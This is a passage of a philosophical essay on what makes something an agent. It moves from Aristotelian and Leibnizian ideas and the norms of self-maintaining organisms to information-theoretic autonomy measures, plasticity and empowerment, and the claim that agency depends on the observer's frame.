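Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it, but current models often check and correct their own work during long tasks. This self-correction strengthens the case for asymmetry but does not affect the other two verdicts, which concern how a system comes to exist and what is at stake for it, rather than how well it performs.

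*Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) adopts the three conditions and notes that a standard model of artificial agents, built on beliefs, desires and intentions, has largely assumed individuality. *Position* (2025) argues that agents based on language models have trouble meeting any of the usual criteria of agency, including the non-biological ones. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) tries to give a program on a public blockchain individuality, but approaches norms only through an economic precondition. A program that had to cover its own costs or shut down would have something at stake, but it would still not rebuild its own parts.

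*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects that both sides in the debate about AI's moral agency treat agency as a property that a system has or lacks. It looks instead at how a model's output acquires meaning and standing in human practice. This approach may be a good way to think about accountability, but it can't explain the agency of a bacterium, which doesn't take part in human practices.

### Does staying alive give a thing norms?

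The view that locates agency in an organism's organisation is closer to Aristotle's than Driesch's was, although only Driesch used Aristotle's word "entelechy". On this view, behaviour comes from the way a body is organised, not from an extra thing inside it. Potter and Mitchell also hold that an organism is a pattern that persists while its atoms come and go, which is much like saying that its form stays the same while its matter changes.

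The order of explanation differs, however. Aristotle explains the growth of an oak's parts by the form of the mature tree. On the modern account, the effects of the parts on one another explain why the form persists, and natural selection explains how such forms arose.

Aristotle's idea of a first entelechy also handles some cases better than the network definition does. Almost all chemical activity in a frozen embryo has stopped, so it is not rebuilding itself and, by the network definition, is not an autonomous system while frozen. Yet it differs from a dead embryo because it can start again when thawed, much as a person can have knowledge without using it.

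The more serious difficulty is the step from what a thing needs to what it ought to do. A bacterium without food will die, but it doesn't follow that it ought to find food. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Jonas's view that existing is the intrinsic goal of metabolism, because an organism continues to exist only by doing something. But activity can be necessary for existence without existence being a goal. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, and we don't think it has failed when a draught blows it out.

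Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that a flame does nothing to compensate for the draught, whereas a bacterium changes its behaviour when conditions get worse. A thermostat also compensates for disturbances, but its existence doesn't depend on the room's temperature. So a system has norms only if it maintains itself and adjusts its behaviour to the conditions it needs. This puts the boundary in a sensible place, but a critic can still ask why the two features together should produce a norm when neither does alone.

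Whether self-maintenance produces norms depends on what counts as a norm. If a norm must give someone a reason to act, or make failure wrong, self-maintenance does not produce one. But it does give an oak, unlike a clock, a standard of success that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. That standard is enough to explain how a change can serve an organism's own ends, although it does not cover the salmon's journey upriver, which serves its offspring.

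## Can it be measured whether a change comes from the system or its surroundings?

One way to tell whether a change comes from a thing or from its surroundings is to trace where the energy for it comes from. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) use this test in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* to separate active behaviour from passive. An active object may have stored its energy earlier, as long as whatever triggers the behaviour does not also power it. A soaring bird counts as passive because it only controls energy that stays outside it.

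The test is easy to apply, but a wound-up clock passes it, and so does a radiation source, which De Florio gives as an example of active behaviour with no apparent purpose.

Rosenblueth and colleagues used energy for the first of several divisions and did not expect it to pick out agents by itself. They next asked whether the behaviour aims at a goal. A clock runs in an orderly way but isn't working towards any final state, whereas a target-seeking torpedo is, and signals from the target correct its course on the way.

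The torpedo also shows why tracing the energy is not enough to find the source of a change. Suppose the torpedo follows a ship's light, and the ship turns left. The torpedo's motor supplies all the power for the torpedo to turn left too, but the ship's movement determines the direction, through light far too weak to push a torpedo. To find the source of the turn in this sense, we have to ask what determined its direction.

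### Measuring influence in bits

Information theory offers a way to put this question in numbers. The entropy of X, written H(X), measures in bits how uncertain we are about X. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has none. If we learn Y, some uncertainty about X may remain, which we write H(X|Y). The mutual information between X and Y is the amount of uncertainty that learning Y removes:

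I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Often we already know a third thing, Z, and want to know what Y adds to it. This is the conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

If two accurate thermometers are side by side, we can learn the temperature from either one, but reading the second adds nothing once we have read the first. The second reading has a lot of mutual information with the temperature, but none conditional on the first.

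Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, build a tentative measure of autonomy from this quantity. Let S be the present state of a system, E the state of its surroundings and S′ the system's next state. In its simplest form, their measure is I(S′;S|E), which is how much knowing the system's present state improves our prediction of its next state if we already know the state of its surroundings. The full measure also takes account of the surroundings' history.

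Conversely, we can measure how much knowing the surroundings improves a prediction of the system's next state when we already know its current state. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, explains that Bertschinger and Olbrich used this quantity, I(S′;E|S), to measure the flow of information into a system. When it is zero, the system is informationally closed.

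### Four systems with one bit each

Some invented examples show how the two quantities behave. In each, S and E can only be 0 or 1, and fair coin tosses set the starting bits.

| How the system changes | Its surroundings | What S adds if we know E | What E adds if we know S |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies E | A fresh random bit each time | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| It flips its own bit | A fresh random bit each time | 1 bit | 0 bits |
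| It becomes 1 if S and E differ, and 0 if they match | A fresh random bit each time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| It flips its own bit | Always the same as S | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the system that flips its own bit while E varies at random, knowing E tells us nothing about S′, so H(S′|E) is 1 bit. If we also know S, we know S′ for certain, so H(S′|S,E) is 0. S therefore adds the difference, 1 bit. Once we know S, knowing E adds nothing, so the other quantity is 0.

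These results seem right for the system that copies E and for the one that ignores it. But a clock would also score very high on this measure, because its present state predicts its next one and knowing the weather adds almost nothing to the prediction. The measure doesn't consider who made the clock or whose purposes it serves.

The system in the third row follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, as does a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. Someone who sees only one switch can't tell whether the lamp is on, but someone who sees both can. Once one switch is known, the other therefore adds a full bit of information about the lamp. The two amounts add up to 2 bits, but the lamp's state contains only 1, so we can't use them to divide responsibility for that state between the switches. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic and accept that we cannot attribute the effect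 to the system or its surroundings alone.

An animal's action often depends on both its own state and its surroundings. Suppose a duck swims upstream when it is hungry and weed is in sight, and not otherwise, and that each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. Without weed, hunger makes no difference. With weed, hunger determines whether the duck swims, and so provides one bit of information. Hunger therefore adds half a bit on average, and by the same reasoning so does the weed. The measure treats the two alike, leaving out the difference that mattered to Aristotle, that the weed moves the duck only because the duck perceives it and wants it.

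### Why watching is not enough

The system in the last row is a simple case of pre-established harmony. S and E run in step, like Leibniz's two clocks, and neither affects the other. The system scores zero on the measure even though it flips its own bit, because E always matches S. Anyone who knows E can already predict S′, so S adds no information. E adds none to S for the same reason, as with the two thermometers.

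A system that tossed a fair coin inside itself at every step would also score zero on both measures, because neither S nor E would help us predict its next state. In the harmony case, the scores are zero because either S or E alone predicts the next state perfectly. Clicks from a steady radiation source come at random, so they are close to the coin-toss case. The source is therefore active by the energy test, but it scores almost zero for determining what it does.

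In the harmony case, we could try ignoring E and measuring only how well S predicts S′. That gives 1 bit, which is correct here. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend this when the system has full control over its surroundings. But suppose instead that S always becomes the opposite of E, and that E flips its own bit. If they start out equal, the record looks like this:

S: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

E: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

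The record is the same as before, although E now controls S. No calculation from the record could distinguish the two systems, however long we watched. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) proposes instead measuring how much a variable's past improves predictions of its future, compared with predictions from external variables alone. This measure would have the same difficulty, because here the past of E predicts everything that the past of S does.

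We could tell them apart by setting E with a coin toss and seeing what S does. The results become 1 and 0 if S still flips its own bit, and 0 and 1 if S becomes the opposite of E. Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" version of their measure that resolves this ambiguity, but to use it we must know how the system and its surroundings interact.

In Leibniz's world, nobody could carry out this experiment. The coin, the experimenter's hand and E all belong to the universe that God took into account when he created S. A single bit that only flips could not match a series of coin tosses, but a soul can follow a much richer law, which God chose knowing how every coin would land. Setting E would therefore not separate it from S, which would change to match exactly as if E had acted on it. If we hit Bayle's dog whenever a coin landed heads, the dog would feel pain each time, and Leibniz would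 still say that the pain came from the dog's own soul.

Only God could break the connection between soul and body, for example by destroying Caesar's soul and leaving his body to walk to the Senate. Leibniz's theory and ordinary causation therefore differ in what would happen in such a case, but we could not test the difference. Experimenters assume that their coin tosses are unrelated to the hidden state of whatever they are testing. They can't prove this, but without this assumption no experiment could show that one thing causes another.

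### Ninety-seven artificial navigators

Albantakis compared measures of this kind on simulated creatures whose brains were tiny networks of on-off units. The brains evolved for at least 50,000 generations, and creatures were rewarded for following a winding path. Symbols on the path marked the left and right turns. In the easiest version, each symbol always had the same meaning. In two harder versions, the meanings changed at random between trials, so it helped to work them out and remember them. Of 150 simulations, 97 produced a creature that completed every path.

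The autonomy measure, based on observing the creatures as they worked, was near zero for the easy task and about one bit for the harder ones. It hardly varied among creatures that did the same task. Albantakis thinks the extra bit is probably the memory of what the symbols meant.

If so, what the measure counts as autonomy originally came from outside. The calculation covered the last four states of the creature's sensors, and a creature might have learned what a symbol meant long before that. With a longer history, the bit might disappear. Suppose a man keeps a promise he made last year. If we know only what happened to him today, his memory explains much of what he does, but if we also know what happened to him last year, his memory may add nothing. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. It seems better to count the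 man's memory as his own, wherever it came from, because it frees him from responding only to what is in front of him.

Albantakis also calculated a causal version of the measure by putting each network into all its possible states, including ones that never occurred during the task, and seeing what came next. This time the results varied widely among creatures that did the same task equally well. Two creatures can therefore behave alike yet differ in how far they determine their own states, which is a serious problem for any test based on behaviour alone.

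Another measure was the share of each movement's direct causes that lay in the units between the sensors and the motors. It varied just as much and did not correlate with the other measures of autonomy. One creature's movements had mostly internal causes, although its network scored low for self-determination. This is possible because the self-determination score concerns what produces a creature's inner states rather than its movements.

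None of this guarantees that the system is a single thing. Albantakis points out that a measure of informational closure may give similar results for one unified network and for two independent ones. Leibniz's pair of diamonds would pass such a test. Some measures require the parts to affect one another, but they need a complete table of what each state of the system leads to. Albantakis had such tables for networks of about a dozen units, but nobody has one for an animal as complex as a duck.

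### Influencing and being influenced

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that an agent needs both to influence its surroundings and to be open to influence from them, so perhaps independence is the wrong thing to look for. They call the first capacity empowerment. A car with a full tank has more of it than a car with an empty one, because it can bring about more outcomes. They call the second plasticity, which is the extent to which an agent's observations can affect its actions.

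Both definitions use directed information, which sums conditional mutual information over time steps. Plasticity measures how much the observations so far help predict each next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal about it. Empowerment reverses the roles of actions and observations. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) notes that the original 2005 definition of empowerment applied only to agents that carry out a series of actions without feedback. The newer definition allows agents to adjust their actions in response to feedback.

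Over a given stretch of time, the two flows of information add up to a fixed total:

I(actions; observations) = I(actions → observations) + I(observations → actions)

This total has an upper limit, which depends on how long the stretch lasts and how many different actions and observations are possible. An agent therefore can't maximize both its influence on its surroundings and their influence on it.

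Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms numbered from 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever. In room i, pulling the lever switches the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a fair coin flip determines its state. In room 0 the mouse has no control over the light, but every change in it gives the mouse new information. In room n the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it. The limit applies only within a single period, so a mouse could learn in one room and then use its control in another.

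Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both capacities. By Leibniz's account, a monad would fail this test, since nothing it encounters influences it. That is a good reason not to equate agency with complete independence.

The proposal has two awkward consequences. The first, which Abel and colleagues point out, is that every agent has zero plasticity if its surroundings are deterministic. Anyone who knew the agent's past actions could then work out everything it had observed, so its observations would add no information. This is the same problem as with the two thermometers. A duck that responded to everything it saw would have no plasticity in a deterministic pond. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on the agent's memory or beliefs instead, since an agent that forgets can be surprised even in a deterministic world.

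The other, more serious consequence is that the measures can't identify which of two things is the agent, although they describe the relationship between them very well. In this theory, an agent and its surroundings are the same kind of thing, because each is a rule for producing the next signal from the signals so far. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the empowerment of its surroundings, and its empowerment equals their plasticity. This makes sense when two people play poker, since each player's actions are the other's observations. But it also means that if a duck has some of both capacities, so does the river it swims in, and by the proposed definition the river would be an agent whenever the duck is.

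### Looking for the asymmetry inside

Ohmura and colleagues object to models of this general kind for the same reason. When a model treats an agent and its environment as two machines that exchange signals, nothing in the mathematics singles out either one. They also reject purely statistical approaches, because better predictions do not show what causes what. Instead, they look for an asymmetry between two levels within the agent.

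They first show how a higher level can turn out to do nothing. Let x be the detailed physical state of a system and X some feature of the whole that x completely fixes, as the motions of molecules fix a temperature. Suppose the next physical state, x′, depends on both:

x′ = p(x, X), where X = b(x)

If we replace X with b(x), we get x′ = p(x, b(x)). This depends on x alone, so we can describe everything the system does without mentioning X.

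To avoid this, their model relies on the separate sequence that selects its targets. If c is this sequence and P is its law, then in simplified notation:

x′ = p(x, error(c, x))

c′ = P(c)

The error is the distance between the present state and the condition that c specifies. For example, c might require two small networks to give the same result whichever of them acts first. Feedback then adjusts the networks' connections until the results agree. When the law P changes c, a new error arises and the system starts to move again. Ohmura and colleagues identify this with the start of an act and say that P plays the role of "I".

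c may not be independent of the physical state, because whatever stores c can be counted as part of that state. If z stands for x and c together, then z′ depends on z alone, and the higher level drops out just as X did. Ohmura and colleagues can reply that we could still change c without directly changing x, as we can turn a thermostat's dial without touching the radiator. That would be a real fact about how the system works, and it would support the claim that the system has two levels, but not the stronger claim that physical laws leave something for an agent to decide.

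A heating timer that lowers a thermostat's target every night at ten has much the same structure. Ohmura and colleagues would exclude it because its target is a number on a scale people agreed on, and they want goals that concern relations within the system. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and acting from a law of one's own. The timer presumably reaches the second. They admit they do not yet know how a system could come to have meaningful goals, or how experimenters could change such a sequence in a brain. So the model describes one way an agent could work, without evidence that any animal works this way.

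### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

All these methods require us to decide in advance what counts as the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nothing is an agent except relative to choices of this kind. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, but treat having a goal and adapting to circumstances as separate conditions. They then argue that each one depends on a choice:

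- Where does the agent end? The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Is it the source of its action? A wrecking ball knocks down a wall, and the wall seems not to be the source of its own fall. But Abel and colleagues, drawing on a method by Kenton and others for finding agents in causal models, say that the answer depends on which variables the model includes.
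- Does it have a goal? Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output.
- Does it adapt? A fixed rule that links each input to an output changes what it does when the input changes, yet the rule itself never changes.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, reaches a similar conclusion from physics. A system behaves as if it had a goal when it ends up in much the same state from many different starting points. In a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, a demon guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. The molecules all end up on the left wherever they start, so the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. This apparent goal disappears if we count the demon and its memory as part of the system. The memory records where each molecule was,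 so different starting points lead to different final states. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw the border of a system.

Part of this dependence is harmless. The gas ends up on the left, and the gas and demon together keep a record of where it started. Both statements are true, but they describe different systems. Similarly, if S copies E and we draw a boundary around both, the changes come from within the boundary, but S still copies E and E does not copy S. We choose which system to ask about, and the answer depends on how that system works.

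The choice of variables matters more, but some choices are worse than others. A model that includes a wall but leaves out the wrecking ball will show the wall falling by itself, and will wrongly imply that it would have fallen without the ball. Samengo makes the related point that if the demon doesn't work on weekends, anyone who thinks the gas wants to shrink will make bad predictions for those days.

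Goals are the hardest case for anyone who wants an answer that doesn't depend on how we describe the system. A working thermostat turns up the heating when the room gets cold and a broken one does not, and that difference is real even if we describe both as pursuing a goal. But it doesn't show that the goal belongs to the thermostat rather than to its owner. To show that, we would need something like the norms that living things have because they must maintain themselves.

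The comparison with physics also counts against the stronger reading of the claim. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting between frames, and whether two trains collide is the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet. They acknowledge that they have not defined their frames mathematically or proved their claim, and that it is unclear how to choose between frames. They have good grounds for saying that we must specify what we are asking about, but they have not shown that all answers are equally good.

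The idea of a real source of action would be harder to defend if every boundary were equally good. A duck's left foot and a patch of river, taken together, would then have as much claim to be an agent as the duck. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, asks what could make some regions of the world agents if the same laws hold everywhere. He proposes to look first for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. Half a duck is much rarer than a whole one, so finding one half makes the other far more likely. The foot and the patch of river have no such connection. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also meet this criterion, so it can only identify possible agents.

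Preferring this kind of boundary, or one around parts that renew each other, is also a choice, as Abel and colleagues could reply. But once we have made that choice, we still have to examine the duck to find out whether it qualifies. Their reply is stronger where the boundary itself breaks down. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. If two gliders collide and one emerges, there may be no fact about which of the two it is, and then no fact about which is the source of what it does next.
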